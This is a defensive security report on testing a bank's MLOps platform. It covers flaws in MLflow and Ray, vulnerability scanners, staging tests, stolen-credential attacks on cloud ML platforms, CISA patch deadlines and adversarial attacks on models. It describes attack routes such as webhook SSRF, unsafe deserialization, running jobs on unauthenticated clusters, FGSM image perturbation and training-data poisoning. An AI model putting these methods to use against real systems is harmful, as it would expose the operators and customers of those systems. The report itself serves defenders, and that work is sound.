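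The lists also disagree about which versions are vulnerable. Tenable's *MLflow < 3.11.0 Authentication Bypass* (2026) and the scanning service Pentest-Tools' *MLflow < 3.10.0* differ over whether version 3.10.0 fixed the missing login, as the advisories do. ProjectDiscovery's *MLflow Webhook SSRF* (2026) says the webhook flaw affects versions above 3.15.0, whereas Tenable's *MLflow < 3.15.0 SSRF(CVE-2026-64849)* (2026) says it affects versions below 3.15.0. Tenable is right, since 3.15.0 contains the fix. ProjectDiscovery probably reversed the sign, but someone who relied on its description would overlook the vulnerable servers.

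Both methods can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a real flaw (a false negative).

| Method | Example of a false positive | Example of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Version check | MLflow 3.10.0, which has the missing login checks but falls below the 3.11.0 that some databases require | Ray 2.9.0 without a login, which is not among the versions that OSV lists for CVE-2023-48022 |
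| Behaviour check | A honeypot that returns an invented list of jobs | A vulnerable server behind a proxy that blocks the scanner's request but not a slightly different one |

Version checks can also go wrong because one product often contains many others. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) examined scans for flaws in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs include, and found 12 reports with errors. Seven were false positives caused by remnants of an old Log4j version in the source code, and in one of these the scanner had not recognised that Log4j was now optional. The other five named the wrong CVE. In one case, developers had updated their product's own copy of Log4j, but another component still brought in a vulnerable one.

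These scans examined source code rather than live servers, but the same problem affects gateways such as LiteLLM. One of the two flaws used in the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated was in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM runs on. LiteLLM's version number alone may not show which version of Starlette an operator has installed.

A version check is still the right tool for some problems, such as compromised packages. A malicious package may behave normally when a scanner contacts it, so it is safer to look for the exact versions that the attacker published. AI-Infra-Guard's developers added such a check for the attack on LiteLLM's packages in March 2026.

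### What four tools can establish

Nuclei, Tenable's plugins, Anyscale's Ray checker and AI-Infra-Guard can all warn about an AI server, but their warnings are not equally strong evidence.

| Tool | What a warning shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclei's templates | The server gave a reply that the template's author associates with the flaw | Flaws without a template, or ones that need an account the tester hasn't supplied |
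| Tenable's AI plugins | Usually that a product is present or has an affected version, and sometimes that it does something unsafe | Flaws without a plugin, or with the wrong version range |
| Anyscale's Ray checker | An outside server could connect to a port that Ray uses | Access from inside the network or through a different outside port |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | An exposed file, an affected version, or only that a product is present | Flaws without a rule |

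Most of the AI plugins that Tenable listed in April 2025 only detect a product, such as MLflow, BentoML or ZenML, and Tenable rates these as informational. They can be useful if the bank doesn't know what its data scientists have installed, but they don't show that anything is wrong. Other plugins compare versions, including one for a flaw in MLflow before 2.12.1 that let users delete files. Only a few, such as the check for Ray's job interface, have names that suggest they test a particular behaviour.

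Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend Anyscale's checker, the script that has an outside server try to connect to a cluster's ports. According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, operators can also run that server themselves, so they can test from another part of their own network and avoid giving Anyscale their addresses and open ports.

Anyscale acknowledges that the checker can be wrong. A firewall may forward traffic from one external port to a different port on the machine, in which case the checker tests the wrong port and reports no exposure. A warning doesn't prove that strangers can submit jobs, because the outside server checks only whether something accepts a connection. The program on that port might require a login or might not be Ray at all.

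AI-Infra-Guard appears to cover the most AI products of the four, though the others may count theirs less carefully. Yang and colleagues listed 1,443 rules for known vulnerabilities in 75 products. Of these, 1,356 check the product's version against a version range. The other 87 have no range and produce a warning whenever the scanner recognises the product. Yang and colleagues call these warnings "inferred", and call a warning "verified" when the scanner has confirmed an exposure directly. For example, one check requests AI agents' settings files and gives a warning only if the server returns a file in the expected format.

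This is a sensible way to label warnings, and more scanners should do it. Yang and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that recognising a product without logging in often shows that it has no login. Their example fingerprint is the page title of Dify, a tool for building AI applications, and a login page can have the same title.

By July 2026, the scanner had grown to 130 products and 1,888 rules, according to AppSec Santa's *AI-Infra-Guard*. Yang and colleagues note that such counts describe "scope, not effectiveness". They expect almost no false positives from rules that match known signatures, but give no measured error rate in their account of this part of the scanner. A correct match on a version rule shows only that the version number falls in the listed range.

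The scanner itself needs protecting. Tencent warns in *AI-Infra-Guard* that the scanner has no login and should not be put on a public network. WatchStack's *ai-infra-guard* lists a flaw in version 4.0 of the scanner (CVE-2026-5585) that let outsiders obtain information through the part of the program that shows task details. If the bank left a copy exposed, an attacker might be able to read the results and learn which of the bank's servers to attack first.

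There appears to be no independent test of how accurately these tools scan MLflow, Ray or similar platforms. Researchers have tested general web scanners more thoroughly. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) reviews this work and reports high false-positive rates in several studies, including one that found them a main obstacle to using both commercial and open-source scanners. Much of that research concerned database attacks and scripts injected into web pages, so its error rates may not apply to a check for a missing login. An operator can roughly gauge a tool's accuracy by scanning one installation known to have a flaw and another with the fix, and seeing whether the tool flags only the first.

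### Language models that look for new flaws

All four tools cover only flaws that someone has already found. Scanners that analyze source code can look for new flaws, and several companies now use language models to do this. Protect AI published an early example, Vulnhuntr, but as of March 2026 had not updated it for more than a year.

On 1 September 2026, the security company Cycode launched a scanner that combines a language model with ordinary rules. Cycode's *Introducing Agentic Code Scanning* reports a test on six applications, each in a version with a published CVE. One was MLflow, with a flaw that lets an attacker read files.

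| Scanner | Injection and file-path flaws found, of 4 | Missing permission checks found, of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Cycode's rules | 3 | 0 |
| Cycode's rules with a language model | 4 | 2 |

Cycode argues that rules can't find a missing permission check because there is no suspicious line of code to match. MLflow's unprotected FastAPI routes are a good example. The code for each route could look normal, and a reader would have to know that a login check belonged there to notice the flaw.

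A rule can also catch a flaw but produce too many other warnings to be much help. The rule that caught MLflow's file-reading flaw produced 573 warnings across MLflow's code, only two of them in the file with the flaw. A developer checking the warnings in order might well have given up before reaching those two.

The test is weak evidence of how well the scanner would do on unfamiliar software. Cycode's chief technology officer, Ronen Slavin, says in *Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* (Smith, 2026) that his team used the six applications to develop the scanner. To limit the risk of overfitting, the team required every improvement to also work on four other applications it had set aside. Slavin calls the published result "an existence proof, not a rate", meaning that it shows the scanner can find such flaws but not how often it will.

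A language model's training data may also include information about published CVEs. Slavin replies that in Jellyfin, a media server, the model traced the flaw through six function calls and started from a different part of the program than the public advisory did. This suggests that the model did more than repeat the advisory, at least in that case.

The scanner also produced 87 possible findings in MLflow, which it reduced to 38 by removing duplicates and grouping those with the same cause. According to Slavin, some were flaws outside the scope of the test. In one, a link in the artifact store led to files outside it. In another, unpacking an archive could write files outside the destination folder. Cycode's announcement doesn't mention these extra findings, which remain the company's claims until MLflow's developers confirm them or someone reproduces them. A flaw found in source code may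 also be harmless if outsiders can't reach that code.

Trend Micro has more confirmed results, though only one is in MLflow. *Introducing ÆSIR* lists flaws that the company's researchers have found with the help of AI agents since mid-2025. The company counts 21 CVEs, but two identifiers appear twice in its list, so there are 19 distinct ones. The MLflow entry, CVE-2025-11200, is a flaw in which weak password requirements let attackers bypass the login. It dates from 2025, so neither company's account gives a new MLflow CVE from 2026.

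Trend Micro's agents suggest possible flaws, but researchers still choose the targets, check the findings and report them. After NVIDIA fixed two flaws in its robotics software Isaac GR00T in August 2025, the researchers examined the fixes, directed an agent to search the new code and found a way around each fix. Scanning repaired code this way could be especially useful for MLflow, whose developers have had to repair the same checks several times.

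### Does publishing exploits help attackers?

The argument against publishing exploits is that they save attackers work. The RondoDox botnet's attempts to exploit the Ray browser flaw would all have failed because of one wrong header, so its operators may not have been able to write a working attack themselves, and a tested Metasploit module would have helped them.

Testing tools can help attackers too. ShadowRay's attackers found open Ray clusters using a callback service that runs on software from ProjectDiscovery, the company that makes Nuclei. CrowdSec describes the Nuclei template for CVE-2026-2652 as the public exploit for that flaw, because sending the template's request is enough to read the job list.

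People who publish exploits reply that operators need proof. A version number may be misleading, and managers are more likely to approve urgent work after seeing a stolen test file than after seeing a score. Defenders also use exploits to write rules that detect signs of an attack in a server's logs.

*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studied that second use for 45 CVEs, mostly in web applications and in devices such as VPN gateways. Of these, 37 eventually had a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, the exploit appeared before the rule, by a median of 22 days.

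The researchers then built Encore, a program that writes detection rules by reading an exploit without running it. Its rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 CVEs, but for 31 of those they matched only the kind of request, so an analyst would still need to check the matches. Encore needs the exploit because advisories seldom contain enough detail. The CVEs' public descriptions mentioned only five of the 136 specific values in its rules, such as web paths and file names. These results are good evidence that defenders can use exploits quickly, but they don't show that most defenders do so.

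The dates for MLflow's flaws don't show that published checks started the attacks.

| Flaw | CVE published in 2026 | Check published | First attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2652, routes without a login | 15 May | 28 May (Tenable) | 20 July |
| CVE-2026-64849, webhook redirects | 17 August | 18 August (ProjectDiscovery), 21 August (Tenable) | Within hours of the CVE's assignment |

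An operator who used Tenable's check for the missing login had more than seven weeks to act before CrowdSec saw an attack, although CrowdSec only started looking four weeks into that period. Attackers were probably exploiting the webhook flaw before either check existed. They could have learned the method from the public report in June, whereas LMDeploy's attacker needed only an advisory.

Larger studies find a similarly weak connection. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) calls public exploit code and real attacks "only loosely linked", because attackers leave much of the published code unused and often use unpublished code. It also cites earlier research showing that attacks increase temporarily after a flaw or its patch becomes public. That increase comes from disclosure as a whole, so some of it would probably remain if researchers published advisories and patches but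 no exploits.

Arguments from timing also depend on dates that are often wrong. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collected dates for 3,756 exploited vulnerabilities. For 2,401 of them, the earliest exploitation date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. In an early version of the data, one source had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. This affected 40% of the exploitation dates and would have made attacks seem to begin as soon as exploit code was published.

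Estimates of how soon exploits appear vary just as widely. Shoaib and colleagues found a median of 12 days after disclosure for serious flaws in CISA's KEV catalog that had a public exploit. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 610 days for exploits that appeared after disclosure, and they cite an older study that found two days. The studies cover different flaws and exploit collections, so the bank can't use any of these figures to determine how long it has to install an update.

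For the simplest flaws in these platforms, withholding an exploit probably gives operators little extra time. Anyone who reads MLflow's fix for the missing login check can see which routes lacked it and request the job list. Withholding makes more sense for attacks that are hard to reconstruct, such as Wiz's attack on Triton, whose last steps Wiz did not publish. Operators could still install NVIDIA's update and test for the flaws without the code that takes over the server.

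## Testing a staging copy: from inventory to repeated checks

Running an exploit is the clearest way to show what an attacker could do, but it can stop a server, overwrite a model or leak real credentials. Testers therefore attack staging, a separate copy of the production system. At the bank, the work starts with written permission and ends with tests that run automatically whenever someone changes the platform.

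### Permission and inventory

The tester first gets written authorisation from the platform's owner. The authorisation lists the addresses and accounts the tester may use, the dates, any forbidden actions and the person who can stop the work. The bank's security team needs a copy, because a tester's request for MLflow's job list looks the same as an attacker's. The bank can't authorise attacks on other companies' systems, so if staging uses a managed cloud platform, the tester also has to follow the cloud provider's rules.

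Next, the tester inventories every copy of the software. A network scan finds servers that other machines can reach, but it misses a copy of Ray that accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on. A malicious web page could still attack that copy. Saglam advises Ray users to search lockfiles, which record the exact version of each library in a project, and base images, from which teams build their own containers. Old versions can also remain in the images that automated build machines use and in notebooks that people leave running for months. A running notebook needs a separate check because Python keeps using the library it loaded at the start, even after someone upgrades the files on disk.

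For each copy, the tester records the running version, the addresses it listens on, whether authentication is enabled, and who maintains it. The inventory should also list the credentials each server holds, which help the tester decide what to test first.

### Building the copy

The tester builds staging from the same container images and settings as production, then replaces every secret and all the customer data. In the LiteLLM break-in that Gund and Maniath investigated, the attackers read keys from the gateway's environment variables. If staging kept production's variables, a successful test would expose production's keys in the same way. Dummy credentials should look real, grant no access and trigger an alert if anyone uses them.

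Copied settings can also cause accidents. If production MLflow has a webhook that notifies the bank's deployment system of new models, and the staging copy keeps it, registering a test model could start a real deployment. The tester should block all traffic from staging to production and allow outbound connections only to decoys and a test website. A snapshot of the whole copy makes it easy to restore after a destructive test.

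Before scanning for flaws, the tester checks who can reach each service by trying every port from the internet, the office network, another server, a notebook and a job running on the cluster. The tester repeats this over IPv4 and IPv6, since a firewall may have rules for only one of them. If the fraud team's Ray job interface can be reached from the marketing team's notebook, for example, anyone who steals a marketing login may be able to run code on the fraud team's cluster.

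### Properties that should survive an upgrade

A test for one CVE can pass once developers block one form of the attack, even if a slightly different request still works. Researchers repeatedly bypassed MLflow's fixes this way. A more durable approach is to specify what the platform must never do and test every release against those rules. For the bank, four such rules cover most of the attacks on MLflow and Ray.

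Every route must refuse a caller without credentials, apart from a few deliberate exceptions such as the login page. The tester takes the list of routes from the installed software, because documentation can leave some out, and tries every request method on each, first without credentials and then with an ordinary account. GitLab's *CVE-2026-3198* (2026) describes a flaw that the second round can find. In MLflow 3.9.0, any logged-in user could list all the gateway's secrets, endpoints and model definitions, because the login component had no permission checks for those routes.

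For each refused request, the tester should send the same request with valid credentials and confirm that it works. Otherwise, a misspelt path or a stopped server could be mistaken for working access control.

Outbound requests must not reach internal addresses, even after a redirect. The tester checks this with the redirecting website and decoy used for MLflow's webhooks. According to MLflow's advisory on Endor Labs, ordinary webhook deliveries had the same flaw as the test function but didn't show the attacker the reply. The tester should therefore also register a model to trigger a real delivery. The same method works for gateways that forward requests and inference servers that fetch images.

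Since version 3.15.0, MLflow has checked the address only after connecting, so a decoy that counts connections would report a failure even though MLflow sent nothing. The tester should look for a request in the decoy's log instead. An attacker might still learn from MLflow's errors which internal ports are open, so it helps to add a firewall rule that blocks the connection.

To check that the job interface requires a valid token, the tester sends a harmless job that writes a marker file, first with no token, then with a wrong one and finally with the right one. Only the last should run. According to Saglam, Ray's token also protects the dashboard and Ray Client, which lets a program on another machine use the cluster. The tester should try these too, because an attacker needs only one unprotected interface.

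The inference server must not load a model from an unapproved writer. The tester tries to replace an approved model both through MLflow and by writing a harmless replacement directly to the storage bucket, using a key that a data scientist might have. The direct write bypasses MLflow's permission checks. If it succeeds, the inference server should still reject the file because its hash doesn't match the approved model's. The approved model must still load; otherwise, the replacement may have failed to load only because the server was broken.

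### MLflow 3.12 and Ray 2.54 with no login

Suppose the bank's staging copy runs MLflow 3.12 and Ray 2.54, with authentication off in both. The tester runs a version check and then tests the servers' behavior. The table shows the results expected from each method, based on the advisories available in early December 2026.

| Problem | Version check | Behaviour check | What each repair changes |
|---|---|---|---|
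| MLflow follows webhook redirects to internal addresses (CVE-2026-64849) | Vulnerable | The decoy gets a request, and a caller without a login sees its reply | 3.15.0 blocks the redirect, and 3.16.0 also blocks internal addresses inside IPv6 ones; a login stops only outsiders |
| MLflow lets users read each other's files (CVE-2026-69148) | Vulnerable | Anyone can read the files | A login stops outsiders; 3.15.0 stops other users |
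| MLflow's job routes need no login (CVE-2026-2652) | Not vulnerable | Anyone can get the job list | Turning on the login closes the routes; upgrading alone does not |
| Ray runs code hidden in a Parquet file (CVE-2026-41486) | Vulnerable | A harmless test file leaves a marker | 2.55.0 fixes it; a token makes no difference |
| Ray runs code hidden in a WebDataset archive | Vulnerable | A harmless test archive leaves a marker | 2.56.0 fixes it; a token makes no difference |
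| Web pages can delete Ray jobs (CVE-2026-27482) | Not vulnerable | Ray refuses a browser's request but accepts one from an ordinary program | A token stops both |
| Ray runs jobs from anyone who can reach it | Usually no warning | A harmless job runs | A token stops it; upgrading to 2.56.0 does not |

According to Action1's *CVE-2026-69148*, MLflow 3.15.0 fixes both the file-reading flaw and the redirect flaw. GitLab lists two fixed versions for the job routes, both older than 3.12, so a version check reports no problem with those routes even though they are open.

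Ray's two file flaws are new kinds of unsafe deserialization. Parquet is a common format for large tables, and Ray adds its own column types to the library that reads it. Tenable's *Ray 2.49.0 < 2.55.0 Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-41486)* explains that when a file uses one of these types, Ray unpickles part of the column's description. An attacker's code therefore runs before Ray reads any rows, so checking the rows for bad data would not stop it. WebDataset stores training examples in archives, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2273* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Ray's reader for these archives.

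Sources differ on the first version affected by the Parquet flaw. Tenable's list starts at 2.49.0, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2272* (2026) includes every release back to the first. Both include 2.54.0, so the difference doesn't matter for the bank. VulnCheck lists only 2.52.0 for the missing token, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) lists the deletion flaw only up to 2.53.0, so neither entry includes 2.54.0.

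The tester confirms the important findings with controlled exploits. For the webhook flaw, the decoy holds a dummy secret, and the tester checks whether MLflow returns it. For Ray, a job and two data files each write a different marker. A marker is enough to prove that code ran, so the tester doesn't install a remote-control program, which would add risk without proving much more.

Upgrading alone could give the bank false confidence, because MLflow 3.16.0 still accepts requests from anyone when its login is off. Ray needs a release newer than 2.56.0 because of the dashboard flaw for which Rapid7 describes a Metasploit module. But even version 2.59 can start a head node without a login, so a version scan could find no problems while the cluster still runs jobs from unauthenticated users.

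Turning on the logins without upgrading also leaves some attacks possible. A colleague with an MLflow account could still use the webhook flaw to reach internal services. A malicious Parquet file from a partner of the bank would still run code, because the data scientist who opens it has a valid token. The bank needs the upgrades, the logins and a new administrator password for MLflow.

The tester should rehearse these changes on staging because they can interrupt ordinary work. The nightly training job will fail without Ray's token, and scripts that record results in MLflow will need usernames and passwords. If the bank discovers these problems in production, someone may turn the login off to get the training job running.

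After the repair, the tester restores the snapshot, applies the same changes and repeats every exploit with new markers, so that nobody mistakes an old file for a new failure. A data scientist then trains, registers and serves a model to check that legitimate work still succeeds. If every exploit fails and the legitimate work succeeds, the bank can apply the repair to production.

The tests then run as part of every build of the platform, and a test that fails or doesn't finish blocks the release. The bank can keep the original copy, with MLflow 3.12 and Ray 2.54, on an isolated machine and run the tests against it too. They should fail there every time, so if they start to pass, something has broken the tests.

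### Stolen credentials on managed platforms

A bank that rents its MLOps platform from a cloud provider usually can't check or upgrade the provider's software, but it can test what an attacker could do with a valid login. Hawkins and Thompson, from IBM's simulated-attack team X-Force Red, studied this on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*.

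In the Azure example, the attacker starts with device code phishing, tricking a data scientist into approving the attacker's login. The attacker gets an access token and uses it to download every model the data scientist can open. On BigML, the attacker finds a key that someone left in public source code and uses it to download private datasets. BigML's keys never expire, so even a key in an old file may work.

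The Vertex AI example takes more steps. The attacker infects one employee's computer through a phishing message, gains more rights on the company network and moves to a machine-learning engineer's workstation. The engineer's command-line tool has stored Google Cloud access tokens there. The attacker uses one to export a model to a storage bucket, then downloads it.

None of these attacks needs a flaw in the platform. They show how much one ordinary account can expose, but not how often criminals steal such credentials, because Hawkins and Thompson assumed the attacker already had them. Someone who can change training data could also poison it by adding or altering examples so that the next model makes mistakes. At the bank, relabelling some fraudulent payments as genuine might teach the fraud model to let similar payments through.

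Hawkins and Thompson released MLOKit, a tool that checks whether a credential works, lists the projects, datasets and models it can open, and downloads selected ones. It uses the platforms' normal interfaces, so a defender can run it to see what these activities look like in the logs. They found few public rules for detecting such activity, and recommend alerts when someone changes training data, tries to list datasets or models, or downloads either.

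Useful alerts are hard to write because data scientists list and download things every day. An account that lists every project within a minute, or exports a model to a bucket it has never used, is probably a better signal than a single download. The bank can test its alerts by giving the tester a staging account with a data scientist's usual rights. The tester lists everything, downloads a marked dataset and model, and changes one training record. The security team then reports which actions it noticed and how quickly.

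The logs have to exist first, so for Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson advise turning on data access logs. They also advise removing external IP addresses and limiting each account to the resources it needs. For BigML, they recommend requiring a second login step, replacing keys regularly and using separate keys with narrower rights. The tester can check those narrower rights by trying to download a dataset with a key that should only be able to request predictions.

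### Where staging misleads

Staging can make the platform look safer than it is. If the staging firewall blocks all outbound traffic, the redirect test will pass on MLflow 3.12 because MLflow can't reach the test website. The tester needs to allow traffic to that site and confirm that an ordinary webhook arrives. Staging can also look less secure than production, perhaps because it lacks the proxy that checks callers' logins.

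| Difference | How staging can mislead | What to check in production without changing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Network rules | Production may have an open port, an IPv6 route or a proxy exception that staging lacks | Firewall rules, listening addresses, and whether ports answer from outside |
| Identities | Production accounts and cloud permissions may be broader | Account lists, roles, the age of keys, and the settings of the cloud metadata service |
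| Data | Production may contain old models, webhooks or forbidden file locations | Registry entries, webhook addresses and model hashes |
| Running software | A server or notebook may still be using an old version | The version and login settings of each running process |

The server's cloud identity often matters most for judging the damage an attack could do. A test with dummy credentials can show that an attacker would reach the cloud metadata service, but not what the real credentials would give access to. The bank can find that out by reading the permissions of the production server's cloud account, without stealing the credentials or opening a customer's record.

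Old data is harder to reproduce because a new staging database won't contain, for example, a model that someone registered in 2023 with a folder on the server as its source. The tester can search production's registry for such models through a read-only account, then recreate any suspicious entry on staging with harmless files. The same search can find models saved as pickles, which the bank may want to replace before it forbids that format.

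Production checks need separate authorisation and should reveal as little as possible. To test for a missing login, the tester can request non-sensitive information, such as a version number, and record only whether the server refused. If that route is deliberately public, the tester needs another that should require a login but returns no customer data. Submitting jobs, creating webhooks and uploading models all change the system, even if the tester means no harm, so these tests belong on staging.

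Comparing the settings of staging and production can show which staging results are likely to hold in production. If both use the same MLflow version and settings, a staging test of MLflow's own redirect check is good evidence about production. A staging test of the firewall is much weaker evidence if a different team maintains production's firewall rules.

### Deadlines and test frequency

How often the bank should test depends partly on how quickly it needs to act. A useful benchmark is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, or BOD 26-04 (CISA, 2026), issued on 10 June, which orders US federal civilian agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and lets them defer others. It replaced a 2021 directive that gave agencies two weeks to fix nearly every recent flaw in the KEV catalog. Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *CISA Directive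 Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

The directive doesn't bind the bank, though CISA encourages other organisations to adopt similar rules. The deadline for each flaw depends on whether the server is public, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. The table follows *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

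| In the KEV catalog | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if the server is not public | Deadline if the server is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
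| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage | 3 days, with forensic triage |

Forensic triage is a quick check for signs that someone has already broken in. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says every KEV flaw that gives total control requires triage within three days, but the table allows 14 days if the server is not public and attackers can't automate the attack.

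MLflow's webhook flaw is in the catalog, and CISA rates it as automatable with partial impact. The bank would therefore have three days to fix it on a public server and 14 on an internal one. Taking a public server off the internet would extend its deadline to 14 days, so the bank could do that first and then upgrade more carefully.

The ratings can change. OpenCVE, a site that records changes to CVE entries, shows that the webhook flaw's impact rating went from partial to total and back to partial. While it was rated total, even an internal server would have had a three-day deadline with forensic triage. A tool that reads the rating only once could give the bank the wrong deadline.

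"Partial" also describes the attacker's control over MLflow itself. If MLflow's cloud account has administrator rights, stealing its credentials could do far more damage than controlling MLflow. The bank should check a public server for signs of credential theft, even though the directive wouldn't require it.

Another gap in the directive is that it considers whether outsiders can reach a server but ignores whether the server reads files from them. If Ray's Parquet flaw isn't in the KEV catalog and CISA decides that attackers can't automate it, an agency could leave an internal cluster unpatched until the next major upgrade. That would be too slow for a bank that loads partners' files every night.

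There may be no deadline for fixing Ray's missing token, because a version check on 2.54 finds no matching CVE. Wiley Rein points out that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch or attacks that begin before a KEV listing. The bank needs its own rule for these cases, and could reasonably treat any server that runs code without a login as if it were on the three-day list.

CISA's ratings are also incomplete. VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of CVEs had the ratings that agencies need, so the bank would have to judge many flaws itself. Tenable reports that only 1% of the flaws CISA examined at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. The urgent share might be larger on an MLOps platform, since many of its flaws let outsiders run code.

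Even the longer deadlines would be a big change for most organisations. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025 and took a median of 43 days. Wiley Rein calls the new deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

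A weekly scan is too slow for a three-day deadline, because a flaw could appear the day after one scan and go unnoticed until the next. The bank should compare its inventory with new advisories and the KEV catalog automatically, at least once a day. CISA's guidance is stricter, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and says agencies should decide within two hours of a KEV listing whether they face a three-day deadline with forensic triage. A team can do that only if it already knows which versions it runs and where.

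The bank should also check daily which services can be reached from the internet, because exposure can shorten a deadline from 60 days to 14, or from 14 to three. The directive requires agencies to update their lists of public addresses every quarter, which is too slow to catch a newly opened port. The bank can test the four properties on staging every night and after every change to the software, its settings or the firewall. It can run the read-only comparison with production daily where it has automated it, and review accounts and permissions more fully each quarter.

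When a flaw needs forensic triage, CISA tells agencies to collect evidence from memory before they install a patch, since restarting the server can erase that evidence. On Wiz's LiteLLM honeypot, for example, restarting first could have erased the best evidence of the miner. Inside Privacy reports that agencies should collect the evidence and install the patch within 24 hours of the KEV listing, and finish a triage report within 72 hours.

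Even three days can be too long. Attackers were exploiting the MLflow webhook flaw about two days before CISA listed it, so a team that waited for the listing and then took three days would have left the server vulnerable for about five days. The bank can act sooner by closing outside access and blocking MLflow's route to the cloud metadata service, if it has already confirmed on staging that MLflow can still reach its database and storage bucket.

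## Why platform security and model behaviour need separate tests

The bank could pass every platform test on its staging copy and still have a fraud model that misses obvious fraud, or it could have an excellent fraud model on a cluster that lets outsiders run jobs. People call both kinds of test "AI security testing", so it's easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other.

### What a model test leaves out

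In a model test, testers send inputs to a model and judge its outputs. For the language model that explains flagged payments, the bank's testers might write 5,000 prompts, some of them ordinary requests and others attempts to make the model reveal another customer's details. They would then count the bad answers.

The platform attacks described so far don't depend on those answers. An outsider can read MLflow's job list or send Ray a command without contacting a model. A few attacks arrive in a request to a model, such as the image link sent to LMDeploy and the tiny chunks that crashed Triton, but they take effect before the model processes the request.

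The 5,000 prompts would get the same answers whether or not the server had these flaws, so a good score is no evidence that the flaws are absent. The testers may not even have used the bank's server, since the same model would give much the same results on another machine.

This argument applies only to tests that judge a model's answers. A tester who sends prompts through the whole application while watching the server's processes and network traffic is also testing part of the platform. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that get a model to misuse its tools, which involve both the model and the platform.

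### A well-guarded cluster and a model that is easy to fool

A secure platform is equally poor evidence of how the model will behave. Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, point out that Kubernetes has two main built-in protections: access rules, which limit what each user or program may do, and network policies, which limit which containers can communicate. Neither detects images or payment records that will mislead a model.

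The researchers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, then altered the images to make it misread them. They used a well-known method, the fast gradient sign method:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓL, shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error. The attacker shifts each pixel in that direction by the same small amount, ε. Calculating the gradient requires a copy of the model.

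The defence runs on Kubeflow, a platform for training and deploying models on Kubernetes. If the model's accuracy on incoming data falls more than 5% below a stored baseline, Kubeflow starts a new training job. For each training image, the job searches in 20 steps for the alteration within a set limit that most misleads the model, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered image. The table gives ranges because the researchers tried three limits for each strength of attack.

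| ε | Original model, altered images | Retrained model, images altered to fool the original | Retrained model, images altered to fool the retrained one | Retrained model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64% correct | 92–95% | 90–93% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 48% correct | 91–93% | 87–89% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 33% correct | 88–90% | 82–83% | 99% |

The improvement came entirely from changing the model, but it was only partial. Most of the recovered scores are still more than five points below the retrained model's accuracy on unaltered images, so a continuing attack would probably set off the system's alarm again.

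The attacker in the experiment is an insider who can start a container and copy the model from shared storage. Stricter access rules might have prevented this attack, which weakens the experiment as evidence for separate tests. Bouras and colleagues did not test an attack by an outsider who has no copy of any model.

At the bank, however, a fraudster might not need a copy of the model. They could make small payments with stolen cards, see which ones go through, and adjust the amounts and timing. The inference server would have to accept each payment because it would arrive as a legitimate request from the payment system. The bank would find this weakness only by testing the model on payments designed to evade it.

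The bank would also struggle to copy the alarm, because measuring accuracy requires the correct answers. The researchers had these for their digits, but the bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until a customer complains weeks later.

### How the tests differ

| | Platform test | Model test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Servers, accounts, network rules and stored files | One version of a model, with its instructions and settings |
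| Method | Send requests, jobs, files and container images that the platform should refuse | Send inputs that might cause mistakes or harmful answers |
| Pass criterion | The platform refuses every forbidden action and still allows legitimate work | The rate of bad answers stays below an agreed limit |
| Repair | Install an update, change a setting or remove a permission | Retrain or replace the model, filter its inputs or restrict its use |
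| Responsible team | Platform engineers and the security team | Data scientists and the staff who approve models |

The main reason not to combine the results in one score is that the two kinds of test have different pass criteria. Correctly reading 95% of altered digits is a good result for a model, but a login that refused 95% of strangers would be useless because an attacker could just try again. Averaging 5,000 good answers with one failed login test would give an almost perfect score.

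The repairs also need different follow-up tests. A login check on MLflow's job routes shouldn't change how the fraud model scores a payment, but retraining the model can change any of its scores. In the Kubeflow experiment, preparing the model for larger alterations reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.4% at best to 98.6% at worst. After retraining, the bank would have to repeat both the attack and its ordinary accuracy tests.

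Model tests also cover failures that involve no attacker. A fraud model may perform badly because customers have changed how they shop, or because the training data included too few small businesses.

### A replaced model and false evidence

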